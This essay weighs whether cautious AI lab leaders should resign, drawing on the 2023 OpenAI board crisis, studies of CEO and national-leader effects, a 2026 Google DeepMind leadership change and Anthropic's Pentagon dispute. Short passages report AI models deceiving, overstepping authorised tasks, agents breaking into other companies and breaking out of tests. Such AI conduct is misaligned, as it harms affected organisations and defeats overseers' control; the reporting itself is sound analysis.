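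Murati became interim chief executive. She had spoken in favour of regulating AI, but wasn't known for wanting to slow it down. By Sunday she was trying to rehire Altman, while the board looked for someone else. The directors approached at least four people: Nat Friedman, the former head of GitHub; Alexandr Wang, who then ran Scale AI; Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch; and Dario Amodei. The Information reported that they proposed that Amodei run OpenAI after it merged with Anthropic. The idea didn't get far, although Sutskever testified that Anthropic initially responded with "excitement", Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*.

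Shear took the job on Sunday night and was in charge of the world's leading AI lab for a day or two. He had put the chance of an AI catastrophe at between 5% and 50%, and he had written that if the current speed of development was 10 and a pause was 0, the industry should aim for 1 or 2. But he also said that he wouldn't have taken the job without the board's support for selling OpenAI's models.

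Early on Monday, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that Altman and Brockman would lead a new AI research team at Microsoft. He also offered a job to anyone at OpenAI who wanted to leave (Hetzner, 2023, *OpenAI wants nothing more than to move on from its CEO fiasco*). Marc Benioff, who runs the software company Salesforce, offered to match their pay.

OpenAI's employees then threatened to accept Microsoft's offer unless the board resigned and brought Altman back. Their letter soon had 505 signatures from a staff of about 700, and eventually about 95% of some 770 employees signed it. Murati signed, and so did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier. That day, Sutskever said publicly that he deeply regretted his part in the dismissal and promised to do everything he could to reunite the company, Hetzner reported.

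Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced an agreement for Altman to return. Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and former Twitter chairman Bret Taylor and economist Lawrence Summers joined him.

### Was the board trying to close OpenAI?

People sometimes describe these events as an attempt to shut OpenAI down for safety reasons. The idea comes mostly from a line in the staff letter, where employees complained that the board had told executives that letting the company be destroyed "would be consistent with the mission".

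According to Sutskever's testimony, executives told the directors after the dismissal that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman didn't return, and that this would go against its mission. Toner replied that the company's destruction would be consistent with the mission. She was answering a warning about what the dismissal might lead to, so her remark shows that she was willing to risk the company, not that she had set out to end it. Sutskever said he could imagine agreeing with her in extreme circumstances, but that he definitely hadn't agreed at the time.

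The directors attributed Altman's removal to his conduct. McCauley testified that they had worried about lies, resistance to oversight and complaints from senior staff, and had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us", as The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. Toner gave similar reasons. Shear, who had asked the board about its reasons before taking the job, said that it hadn't removed Altman over any specific disagreement about safety.

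The board's actions that weekend also look more like an attempt to replace the chief executive than to shut the company down. The directors appointed two interim chiefs, approached other candidates, and proposed a merger that would have passed OpenAI's research to another frontier lab. Safety did matter to them, since a board that can't trust its chief executive can't tell whether the company is being careful.

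### Staff, money and a leader who wants to stop

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman and used it, but they couldn't keep him out. Staff could leave together because Microsoft had the money and computers they needed to continue their work elsewhere. Staff also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Once 505 of about 700 employees, or 72%, had threatened to leave, even someone who agreed with the board had to wonder how much of the company would be left. That probably helps explain why the share threatening to leave rose to 95%.

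Employees could sign for reasons other than loyalty to Altman. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she signed because she feared her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety. This was also a replacement argument, and it helped defeat a board that had acted partly out of concern about oversight.

Fried thinks the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted, since Altman stayed and many of the people most worried about safety left. He and Reiter found an earlier example at the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's, whose parent company, Unilever, had agreed to let independent directors protect the brand's social mission. In 2021, those directors refused to renew the licence of its Israeli distributor. Unilever overrode them the next year and gave the distributor permanent rights. Two cases don't prove much,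 but in both, people with a formal right to put principle first lost to people with more money.

Neither case shows what would happen if a popular leader wanted to stop. In 2023, OpenAI's employees could protect their shares, their work and their chief executive by signing the same letter. If Altman ordered a shutdown, employees loyal to him would have to choose between supporting him and protecting their shares and work. Nobody knows how many would follow him. He could prepare far better than the board did, by explaining the danger to staff for months and winning over the directors.

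But Musk's majority of the votes would not stop investors from offering his researchers jobs elsewhere. He could shut down SpaceX's AI division, keep control of the company, and still lose most of the division's researchers to Meta. A pause of a few weeks gives people much less reason to leave, since they keep their jobs and expect the work to start again. The longer a pause lasts, the more a leader has to rely on staff who agree with it.

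## How much leaders matter in other organisations

The head of a frontier lab can order at least a short pause. A leader considering resignation also needs to know how different the lab would be under someone else. The personal version of the replacement argument is strongest for a leader who is easy to replace as a builder of AI but hard to replace as a source of caution. It is weaker if the lab would slow down a lot without them, since leaving might then make the world safer for a while, or if their successor would be just as cautious, since staying would then add no protection.

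Economists have tried for decades to measure how much companies and countries depend on their leaders. They have mostly studied profit, growth and spending, so their work is better evidence about replacing a leader who builds than about replacing a cautious one.

### Managers who change companies

A company can do well under a chief executive who contributes nothing, because it has a good product or the economy is booming. In *Managing with Style*, Bertrand and Schoar (2003) tried to separate the person from the company by following slightly over 500 managers across about 600 large American firms. Each manager had worked for at least two of the firms, for at least three years at each. For each firm and year, the researchers estimated what to expect given the firm's usual behaviour, the year and circumstances such as the firm's size. Then they checked whether the remaining differences followed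 managers from one job to the next.

Managers carried their habits from one company to the next to a fair extent. If a manager's first company spent one percentage point more on research than expected, the second tended to spend about 0.65 points more. Managers at the 75th percentile raised the annual return on assets by about 3 percentage points, while those at the 25th lowered it by about 3. That 6-point gap is large compared with the sample's average return of 16%.

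The chief executive wasn't always the person who mattered most. Bertrand and Schoar's model explained 25% of the variation in how many companies a firm bought. Including the identities of chief executives raised this to 28%, and including those of finance chiefs and other senior managers raised it to 36%. Most of the increase from 28% to 36% came from division heads and chief operating officers. A lab that loses its chief executive but keeps the people who run research and products might therefore change less than outsiders expect.

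But a board that has already decided to buy up competitors will look for a manager who has done it before, and the purchases may then look like the new manager's doing. Bertrand and Schoar tested for this by pretending that each manager had joined the second firm three years early. The link between managers' policies at the two firms almost disappeared, so the changes in policy mostly came after the manager arrived. They concede that a board could still have chosen the policy and waited for the new manager before starting, and they don't claim to have measured managers' causal effect.

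### Why resignations are poor evidence

The same problem is worse when leaders leave. Suppose a company earns 10% in a typical year, but luck makes some years better or worse. After a year at 4%, the board dismisses the chief executive. The next year's expected profit is 10% whoever is in charge, so the new chief executive will appear to have added 6 points without having made any difference.

The bias can also run the other way, as it seems to with start-ups whose founders lose the top job. In a simple comparison, start-ups that replace a founder do worse than those that don't. Ewens and Marx (2018), in *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance*, suspected that struggling start-ups were more likely to replace their founders. They used changes in 14 American states' laws on non-compete agreements, which limit where people can work after leaving an employer. These changes made outside executives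 easier or harder to hire for reasons unrelated to how any one start-up was doing. After this correction, replacing the founder appeared to improve performance.

Leaders choose when to resign, and others choose when to dismiss them, so a before-and-after comparison mixes the effect of a departure with the reasons for it. Suppose investors press a lab to cut its safety testing, the chief executive resigns over it, and the lab then cuts the testing. The resignation would appear to have caused the cut, but the investors might have won even if the chief executive had stayed. A different chief executive might wait to leave until a trusted deputy is ready. Little would then change after the departure, which would make leaders look unimportant.

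Sudden illness and death are better tests because nobody chooses them in response to the organisation's prospects. A failing company may still make its leader ill, but researchers can check for that.

### When the leader is suddenly gone

Bennedsen, Pérez-González and Wolfenzon (2020), in *Do CEOs Matter?*, matched the hospital records of chief executives to the accounts of 12,753 Danish firms between 1996 and 2012. A chief executive's ten-day stay in hospital lowered the firm's operating profitability by half a percentage point, or 5.8% of its average level, and also reduced investment. A stay this short can have such an effect because people miss work for much longer than they are in hospital. Employees who spent four to six days in hospital missed 39 days of work that year, compared with seven for those who had no hospital stay.

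The result held when Bennedsen and colleagues looked only at illnesses that doctors don't link to stress, so bad business probably wasn't causing the illness. It also held for the deadliest diseases, for which few people would delay treatment until a quiet month. The effect was about half as large when other senior managers went into hospital. The chief executive's absence did particular damage in fast-growing firms and firms with highly educated staff, and AI labs fit both descriptions well. The effects were also large in family firms and firms with no board, but these were mostly small and medium-sized businesses, much smaller than OpenAI.

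When a chief executive is in hospital, researchers can compare how the firm does with and without them. This comparison shows that somebody has to do the job, but a permanent successor might do it equally well. Deaths are more useful here because they let researchers compare the old leader with whoever takes over.

Becker and Hvide (2015), in *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?*, studied 16,127 young Norwegian firms whose founder owned more than half the shares. The founder died in 205 of them. They paired each of these firms with a similar one whose founder lived, and compared how the two changed. The founder's death reduced survival by about 25% and doubled the chance of bankruptcy. The firms showed no sign of recovery four or five years later, though Becker and Hvide had expected a dip followed by a recovery.

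The published version, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and includes founders with smaller stakes. Among the larger start-ups, sales fell by about 60% on average. The damage was less marked if the founder had put up money but didn't work at the firm, according to Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?*

Part of this effect could be the shock of suddenly losing any boss. Becker and Hvide therefore compared the deaths of founders who were chief executives with the deaths of hired chief executives. Both should cause upheaval, but the founders' deaths did much more harm. Founders of young firms seem to contribute something that a replacement can't easily supply.

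It is less clear whether this is still true once a firm has grown. In the 2015 draft, Becker and Hvide found no effect in the largest fifth of their firms, though those firms varied so much that an effect would have been hard to detect. They also cite a 1985 study of sudden deaths among senior managers at 53 listed American companies. Share prices fell on average when a chief executive died, but rose when the chief executive was also the founder, apparently because investors thought that some founders had stayed too long.

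Jenter, Matveyev and Roth (2024), in *Good and Bad CEOs*, found something similar for chief executives in general. Share prices often rose after a chief executive died, especially an old one, and the reactions predicted how the business later performed. The paper's 2026 version covers 449 deaths at listed American firms, 152 of them sudden. Its results weaken the argument that a leader should stay because leaders matter, since a leader can matter by making things worse.

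### National leaders and their successors

Countries have no exact equivalent of a company's board, and some of their leaders face almost no constraints. Jones and Olken (2005), in *Do Leaders Matter?*, examined 57 national leaders who died in office of natural causes or in accidents between 1945 and 2000. They left out assassinations because a country's troubles might have provoked them. For each leader, they compared economic growth in the five years before the death with growth in the five years after.

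Growth varies a good deal even when nobody dies, so they tested whether it changed by more than usual around the deaths. It did, with a variance 31% higher than normal. They converted this into an effect size with a formula that can be written as:

θ² = (*J* − 1)σ² / [*T*(1 − ρ)]

Here θ is how much a leader who is one standard deviation better adds to annual growth. *J* is the variance around the deaths divided by the normal variance, or 1.312. The usual year-to-year variation in growth, σ, is about 6 percentage points, and *T* is five years. ρ is the correlation between one leader's quality and the next one's. If ρ is 0, θ² = 0.312 × 36 / 5 ≈ 2.25, so θ is about 1.5 percentage points of growth a year, which is a very large effect for one person to have on a national economy.

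ρ may be the most important part of the formula for someone deciding whether to resign. If ρ were 1, every successor would be a perfect copy of the previous leader, and a leader's death would change nothing, however powerful the leader had been. Jones and Olken point out that their test could then miss leaders' influence altogether. Similarly, the head of a lab could have enormous influence over safety and still resign without changing it, provided that the board would choose a successor with the same attitude.

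Growth rose after a leader's death about as often as it fell, and the average change was close to zero. In China, growth averaged 1.7% a year under Mao Zedong and 5.9% afterwards. Knowing only that a leader was about to go would have given little reason to predict either improvement or decline.

The effect came from autocracies, where a leader one standard deviation better added about 2.1 points a year. Jones and Olken detected none in democracies. The effect was especially strong where autocrats had no political parties or legislature to constrain them. This fits the Danish finding about firms without boards, and suggests that a change of leader would matter more at SpaceX or Meta than at a lab whose head answers to someone else.

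*Leader Value Added*, by Easterly and Pennings, challenges the contrast between autocracies and democracies. It estimates the contribution of individual national leaders instead of leaders in general. Few had a statistically significant effect on growth, and leaders of non-democracies were no more likely to have one than leaders of democracies. The paper also found that average growth during a leader's time in office is a nearly useless guide to what that leader contributed. A lab's safety record under its current head could be an equally poor guide to that head's contribution.

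### Do the effects survive closer inspection?

*Managers with and without Style*, by Fee, Hadlock and Pierce (2013), is the most direct challenge to Bertrand and Schoar. They studied American companies that lost a chief executive for reasons other than a board decision. An earlier draft, *Managers Who Lack Style* (2011), covered 8,615 firms from 1990 to 2007 and counted departures caused by death, health problems and, in some tests, ordinary retirement. Investment, borrowing, asset growth and profitability changed no more than usual after the departures.

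When the departure was a choice, company policy did change by an unusual amount, and more so if the firm had a deeper pool of candidates. Fee and colleagues conclude that new chief executives probably do cause changes, but that boards expect those changes when they hire them. They found no sign that managers carry a style from one employer to the next. They also argue that the standard statistical test in this field, which Bertrand and Schoar had used, isn't suitable for finding such styles.

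Bertrand and Schoar's test with false arrival dates answers part of this, since it doesn't rely on the disputed method alone. Schoar, Yeung and Zuo (2020), in *The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk*, also followed managers between firms and found that they affect how exposed a company is to swings in the wider market. But neither study can rule out that boards hired particular managers to carry out plans they already had. The objection about ρ also applies to the finding of Fee and colleagues. If a chief executive dies and the board looks for someone similar, policy may stay the same even though a different sort of person would have changed it.

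If Fee and colleagues are right, the reason a leader leaves a lab affects who comes next. When a cautious leader falls suddenly ill, a board that is content with that caution will probably try to preserve it in choosing a successor. But a board that has forced the leader out for being too cautious will look for someone less cautious, which will be easier if there are many qualified candidates.

Researchers also dispute how much of the apparent effect of chief executives is luck. They often calculate how much of the variation in companies' profits is associated with who the chief executive is, after allowing for the year, the industry and the company. Markus Fitza did this in 2014 and got 17.7%. He then replaced the profits with random numbers and still got 13.3%. He concluded that only about 4% to 5% was clearly more than chance.

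Quigley and Graffin (2017) repeated the exercise in *Reaffirming the CEO Effect Is Significant and Much Larger Than Chance* and got similar results, but interpreted them differently.

| Calculation | Share explained, real profits | Share explained, random numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Fitza's original method | 17.7% | 13.3% |
| Same method, repeated by Quigley and Graffin | 18.0% | 11.0% |
| Same, adjusted for the number of chief executives | 13.0% | 0.0% |
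| Multilevel model | 21.8% | 0.1% |

Almost all of the 11.0% comes from the number of averages used in the calculation. Quigley and Graffin had 20,348 yearly profit figures from 1,399 companies with 3,627 chief executives. Giving each chief executive a separate average, on top of one for each company, adds 3,627 − 1,399 = 2,228 averages. Even with random data, each added average would account for about 1/20,348 of the variation by fitting noise, so together they would account for 2,228 / 20,348, or 10.9%. The adjusted calculation removes this false effect. The multilevel model, which treats chief executives as grouped within companies and companies within industries, avoids nearly all of it.

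Fitza (2017), in *How much do CEOs really matter?*, replied that the random numbers in his first test had been too simple because they were independent of one another. A company's luck can last for years, for example if it happens to own the right patent. With more realistic assumptions about chance, he found that the effect of chief executives was almost indistinguishable from luck whichever method he used. Berry and Fowler (2021), in *Leadership or luck?*, designed another test to separate leaders' effects from luck. They found significant effects for political leaders, particularly outside democracies, but little evidence that chief executives influence their firms' performance.

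So it would be unwise to rely on a figure like 22%. But even if the true figure were near zero, that wouldn't show that chief executives are powerless, because these calculations measure the effect of differences in how leaders behaved. If every chief executive in an industry chooses to race, the measured effect of leadership will be small, even though any of them might have been able to stop.

### What this means for an AI lab

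The evidence that founders are hard to replace is strongest for tiny firms. In Becker and Hvide's draft, a firm with five to eight employees was already in the second-largest fifth of firms. Anthropic had more than 5,000 employees in July 2026, judging by the share who signed that month's letter. Sam Altman, Dario Amodei, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk all helped found their companies, and each may be unusually good at attracting money and researchers. But a large company has many other people who know how to keep it going, and the studies of bigger firms give much less reason to think it would collapse if its founder left.

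A founder's caution may be harder to replace. Nearly every board looks for a chief executive who can make money, but fewer look for one willing to give it up, so successors will tend to resemble one another in commercial skill. That would make ρ high for commercial skill and low for caution, as the personal version requires. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured how safely or ethically an organisation behaved. Ownership also complicates the argument, because directors chosen by Anthropic's trust or OpenAI's foundation could make caution a condition of the job, while an ordinary board would find that harder to justify to shareholders.

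A few studies look beyond money, with mixed results. Jones and Olken found that inflation changed after autocrats died, but saw no unusual change in wars. They warn that, because wars are rare, they may have had too few cases to detect a change. *Swineherds and Hogs on Ice*, a study of chief judges on American state supreme courts, found no evidence that the chief's personal leadership affected how often the judges agreed. But a chief judge has little power over colleagues, much less than a lab's chief executive has.

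Theory also gives a reason to expect larger effects at AI labs. Dessein and Santos argue in *Managerial Style and Attention* that managers in complicated settings concentrate on what they already understand, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different companies. A leader from safety research might notice warnings that one from sales would overlook. Nobody has tested whether this happens at AI labs.

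A leader's effect on the risk of a serious accident would be very hard to test. Suppose a lab with a careful leader has a 1% chance of a serious accident each year, and a lab with a careless leader has a 3% chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual significance level, researchers would need roughly 760 lab-years of data for each kind of leader. The five main American labs together would take about 300 years to produce that much data for both kinds. Leaders will have to decide whether to quit without that evidence, and they will learn more from what they know about their likely successor than from any average across thousands of companies.

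A resignation can also signal to the public that a product is dangerous, which matters to critics of staying, but a chief executive's sudden death does not. Studies of sudden deaths can help a leader estimate the harm that a replacement might do, but they leave out any effect of that signal.

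## Whether successors and rival firms have been less careful

A leader who stays because someone worse would take over is predicting how a deputy or a rival company would act. In 2026 one frontier lab got a new leader, and another turned down work that its rivals then accepted, so there is now some evidence on both predictions.

### The handover at Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026, Demis Hassabis gave up running Google DeepMind, though not in protest, and its chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations. Hassabis stayed as chairman, became Alphabet's chief scientist, and kept running Alphabet's drug discovery company, Isomorphic Labs. In a memo quoted in Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*, he told staff that artificial general intelligence (AGI), the human-level AI he had worked towards all his life, felt "close at hand". He wanted "time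 and space to focus on the big picture".

People outside Google disagreed about the real reason (Constantin, 2026, *Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it*). Two people familiar with Hassabis's thinking said that nobody had pushed him out and that he had struggled to enjoy being a technology executive instead of a scientist (Albergotti, 2026, *Demis Hassabis was shifting away from DeepMind CEO duties for a year*). But Google was also losing the race, and both explanations could be true. Its next flagship model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, was months late, and in April co-founder Sergey Brin had urged hundreds of DeepMind staff to move faster (Cai, 2026, *Inside the Google executive moves that led to its big AI reshuffle*).

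Google's leaders wanted to move faster after the change. Sundar Pichai wrote that "we have to accelerate all this work". Kavukcuoglu promised to operate with "absolute intention and velocity", but added that the mission of building AI responsibly hadn't changed. One Google executive told Albergotti that people there felt the new arrangement would speed up AI development.

That is roughly what the personal version of the replacement argument predicts, but a lab can speed up without becoming careless. Cai reported that senior people in Google's cloud division expected Kavukcuoglu's appointment to ease their quarrels with DeepMind over scarce AI chips. Settling those quarrels would make the lab faster without removing any safety test.

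The timing of the handover is also unclear. According to Albergotti, Hassabis had been passing his duties to Kavukcuoglu for at least a year. Five people told Cai that Kavukcuoglu had already overseen model development for more than a year, and two said that Hassabis had begun to withdraw from managing Gemini soon after it started in 2023. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) quotes an engineer who couldn't remember ever seeing Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that he was present and worked both London and California hours.

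If Hassabis had already handed his successor, say, 80% of the decisions that affect safety, comparing the lab before and after August would show only a fifth of the difference between the two men. Google had in effect tried out the successor before appointing him. This is probably common, since boards and owners like to promote people they know. When a leader who delegates heavily leaves, most of the change in who makes the decisions may therefore have already happened.

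### Four months under Kavukcuoglu

New models did come out faster. Mills (2026) reported in *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* that Google unveiled Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September, nearly a year after its previous flagship generation, and that Gemini 3.5 Pro never appeared. 财联社 (2026) reported in *谷歌连发“王炸”模型，逆袭背后秘诀何在？* that by the end of November Google had released four versions of Gemini 4 in about 50 days.

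As the new head of the lab, Kavukcuoglu can't take much of the credit or blame for the burst of releases. Google had said it was training Gemini 4 before the handover, and Hassabis praised the model by name in his memo. Kavukcuoglu told موريس (2026), in *«ديب مايند»: نماذجنا للذكاء الاصطناعي تطور نفسها*, that the lab had placed the right bets six or seven months earlier, which would be April or May. The four versions also differ partly in whether Google tuned them for speed or for deeper research, so they aren't successive steps towards more dangerous AI. In December, 凤凰网 concluded that nobody could yet attribute the releases to the change of leader.

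Google's handling of Argon doesn't look obviously less careful than what came before. The company gave the model first to a small group of trusted organisations that defend against cyberattacks, and took part in the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), dated 13 October, describes Google's approach to safety. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) is more than 90 pages long and covers outside testing, the risk of losing control of the model, and the model's tendency to cheat or overstep its instructions.

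Hassabis's own record was uneven. In spring 2025, while he ran the lab, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card, a document describing a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google had promised to publish this kind of information at an international summit in Seoul the year before. Fortune (2025) reported that a spokesperson called the card "forthcoming" on 2 April, but it still hadn't appeared a week later. Google published the card later that month, and when it released its next flagship model, Gemini 3 Pro, it published a separate safety report.

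The successor has done at least as well on disclosure so far. Disclosure is a weak test of care, since a lab can publish a long report about a model it shouldn't have built. The safety rules behind the Argon report also come from Hassabis's time. In April 2026, Google DeepMind issued version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework, which names the abilities that would make a model dangerous.

Google's statements about self-improving AI, which many people worried about catastrophe fear most, are more troubling. In the October report, Google found "no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI R&D" from Argon, although AI was automating some parts of the work. At the end of November, Kavukcuoglu attributed the lab's latest jump in ability and its faster releases to self-improvement. He also said Google would never entirely give up human oversight.

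These statements may be compatible. Automating a few slow steps could help a lab a great deal without making the whole process much faster, and the later models may have contributed more than Argon did. But an outsider can't tell which statement better describes the lab. It also isn't clear that the change of leaders caused this, because Cai reported that Brin had been steering resources towards self-improvement for months before August. At a lab inside a bigger company, the people above the leader may influence its pace more than the leader does.

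The staff changes are just as hard to interpret. Jeff Dean left on the day of the announcement with three senior colleagues, including Oriol Vinyals, who had led Gemini's technical work with him. In *Google's AI leadership shuffle*, Axios reports that Google said the two moves weren't connected. Google also moved several non-technical teams from DeepMind to the parent company. Some staff under the departing leaders had been free to pursue research that didn't help train Gemini, and after August they didn't know what would happen to that work. They worried that the lab would have less protection from Google's commercial interests. Kavukcuoglu told موريس that the departures hadn't affected the lab's work.

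Four months without a disaster are almost no evidence of whether the new head has been less careful. Even if the new head had tripled the lab's yearly chance of a serious accident from 1% to 3%, there would still be a 99% chance of no serious accident by December. The case does show how a replacement can happen without a clean break, but that makes it a poor guide to what would follow if a strong-willed chief executive suddenly left.

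### The Pentagon finds other suppliers

The argument was tested faster for companies. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each, and Anthropic's Claude became the first of the leading models to work on the Pentagon's classified networks. Officials later insisted on being able to use the models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop its limits on fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On 26 February 2026, Dario Amodei wrote that the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

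The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk. That night, Sam Altman announced that OpenAI had agreed to put its models on the Pentagon's classified network. xAI had accepted the Pentagon's terms a few days earlier. In April, Google signed a deal that allowed classified use for any lawful government purpose. Microsoft, Amazon and others made similar agreements, leaving Anthropic the only holdout, Nolan reported.

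So the first replacement came within hours. Switching software was slower, since Trump gave the military six months to phase out Claude, but the Pentagon could have bought AI from any of several other companies and needed only one to agree. If each of four rivals independently has a 50% chance of accepting, the chance that at least one does is about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). If each has only a 20% chance, it is still 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). A lone refusal is therefore a poor way to deny the Pentagon anything, unless it also makes the other companies less willing to sell.

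Whether the replacements were less careful depends on their contracts. Altman said that OpenAI's agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and kept people responsible for the use of force, which were Anthropic's two concerns. But it also let the Pentagon use the models for all lawful purposes, so critics doubted that it ruled out anything the law allowed. Altman admitted within days that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI added more explicit wording on surveillance. Google's terms look weaker. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, called their restrictions "meaningless weasel words", and more than 580 Google employees signed a letter asking Pichai to reconsider.

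Anthropic had good reason to think that other companies would accept weaker limits than its own. But its refusal may have improved OpenAI's terms. Altman had to explain his deal while the public was arguing about surveillance and autonomous weapons, and he might not have gone back for clearer wording if Anthropic had quietly signed in February. Nobody can know what contract OpenAI would have signed in that case, but Anthropic plausibly influenced how OpenAI did the work even after losing it.

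### What the refusal cost Anthropic

Anthropic lost a contract worth up to $200 million, about what the company earned every 26 hours by the third quarter of 2026. The designation was a bigger threat because it could scare off other customers who did business with the military. Anthropic told a court in March that the government's actions could cost it billions of dollars in revenue that year.

Courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August, a federal court in California found that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In September, an appeals court voted 2–1 to uphold the other, which was made under a different law. That ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

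Yet by November Anthropic was able to hold its record stock-market listing, despite having given up an important customer and angered its own country's government. It might have earned more without the dispute, but it plainly kept its place among the leading labs. This is evidence against the view, held by some leaders, that every costly act of restraint is the start of a collapse.

Google faced a smaller backlash for agreeing. Some employees resigned, and in May a group of DeepMind staff in London started a campaign for a union. Google declined to recognise the union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service.

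The dispute is still only a partial test of what would happen if a lab stopped. Anthropic refused one use of a model it had already built, and went on training new ones. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic overnight because OpenAI had a similar product ready to install. If the leading lab refused to build a new kind of model, no rival could supply one until it had built its own. The argument that someone else will do it is therefore much more reliable for work that several companies can already do than for work that only one is close to being able to do.

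### What became of Project Maven

The closest precedent is Google's withdrawal from Project Maven in 2018. Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out objects in drone footage, and Google had a small share of the work, worth at least $9 million. Thousands of employees signed a letter of protest and about a dozen resigned. That June, Google said it would not renew the contract when it ran out in 2019. It then published AI principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms.

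Work on Maven continued without Google. Palantir, a data company that has always sought military customers, became the main contractor, and Amazon and Microsoft took on some of the work. In 2024 the US Army gave Palantir a contract worth up to $480 million for the system that grew out of Maven, and a year later the Pentagon raised the limit to almost $1.3 billion.

Google's protesters could fairly say that the replacement was less reluctant than Google had been. Maven grew after Google left, so the exit didn't stop the programme, but it is harder to know whether the protesters delayed it. With Google's engineers, Maven might have improved faster, and the military might have come to depend on it earlier. Or Palantir might have won the larger contracts anyway, since it understood the customer.

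The withdrawal did change Google for a while. Its pledge lasted more than six years, until the company removed the language on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Fourteen months later it signed the classified deal with the Pentagon. By then, several rivals were selling AI to the military, and Google's principles had become a commercial disadvantage that its leaders were free to drop.

This suggests that replacement can undo restraint slowly, even when the first refusal holds. A company gives up some work and its rivals take it. The customer gets used to buying from the rivals, the company sees that its refusal hasn't stopped the work, and later managers ask why it should keep losing money. Anthropic's refusal is less than a year old, so later managers haven't yet had to decide whether to keep it.

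### Do the careful and the less careful behave differently?

In 2026, the carelessness that Anthropic fears in its rivals is not so easy to find at OpenAI, a natural place to look because Anthropic's founders left it.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its safety chief, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. Shelving the model was a sacrifice, because OpenAI had already paid to train it and its rivals were selling theirs.

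It was also a fairly short one, because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Cancelling a release doesn't necessarily stop a lab from using a model internally or learning from it. Anthropic's six-week delay came before the main training, so it postponed the new abilities. That makes it more useful than OpenAI's decision to someone worried about AI escaping from inside a lab, though OpenAI's decision may be more useful to someone worried about what customers might do with a deceptive model.

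The table sets some of the restraint at three labs beside some of the retreats.

| Lab | Restraint | Retreat |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Withheld Claude Mythos Preview from general release, delayed its next model and refused the Pentagon's terms | Dropped its promise to pause |
| OpenAI | Paused some training twice and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Took classified work on the day the government cut off Anthropic |
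| Google | Gave Gemini 4 Argon first to cyber defenders | Released Gemini 2.5 Pro without a model card and dropped its pledge on weapons |

Without knowing these companies' reputations, it would be somewhat hard to rank them by how careful they have been from this evidence. Anthropic has probably given up the most, mainly because of the Pentagon. But all three have held something back, and each has abandoned or broken a promise or taken work that another lab refused on principle.

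Counting episodes of restraint can also mislead, because a lab with more accidents has more occasions to show restraint. OpenAI's first pause came after its agents had broken into other companies. A lab with better controls might have had nothing to pause for. Mills reported that both OpenAI and Anthropic were investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which their agents misbehaved. Nobody can use this to compare the labs without knowing how many agents each one runs and how hard it looks for misbehaviour.

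Delays are also ambiguous evidence of caution. Gemini 3.5 Pro was months late, a longer delay than either Anthropic's or OpenAI's, but Google's sources blamed weak performance in areas such as coding, not danger. The delay may have given the public as much extra time as a deliberate pause would have, but it is no evidence of how careful Google is.

If a careful leader would act much like the likely alternatives, the case for staying is much weaker. In the earlier break-even example, leaving needed a 12% chance of causing a slowdown to be justified if the successor added 2 points of risk, but only a 3% chance if the successor added half a point. Even a small chance of alarming a government might then outweigh the benefit of staying.

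But the gap could also be small because the careful lab has made its rivals more careful. If Anthropic delays a model by six weeks and OpenAI, not wanting to look reckless, delays one by four, the difference is only two weeks. But if OpenAI wouldn't have delayed at all without Anthropic's example, Anthropic's presence has added a combined ten weeks of delay at the two labs. Amodei makes a similar claim when he says that rivals copy Anthropic's practices to win over recruits. Someone who looked only at the two-week gap would badly underestimate how much caution might be lost if Anthropic closed.

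The same pattern could arise without imitation. All the labs saw AI agents break out of tests in 2026, heard the same complaints from their staff and faced the same politicians, which may have made them more cautious. If so, closing one lab would change the others' behaviour very little. It would help to know whether rivals tend to act soon after Anthropic does or after a frightening incident. OpenAI's clearest acts of restraint followed problems with its own models. That suggests incidents mattered more than imitation, though a few months of events is limited evidence.

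The Pentagon dispute is the best evidence that the labs aren't interchangeable. They faced nearly the same demand from the Pentagon within a few months, and Amodei's lab refused despite serious consequences. His refusal is hard to explain if all chief executives are equally helpless in the race. But the Pentagon quickly found another lab, which weakens the case that having him there makes the world much safer.

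### The oversight that DeepMind never got

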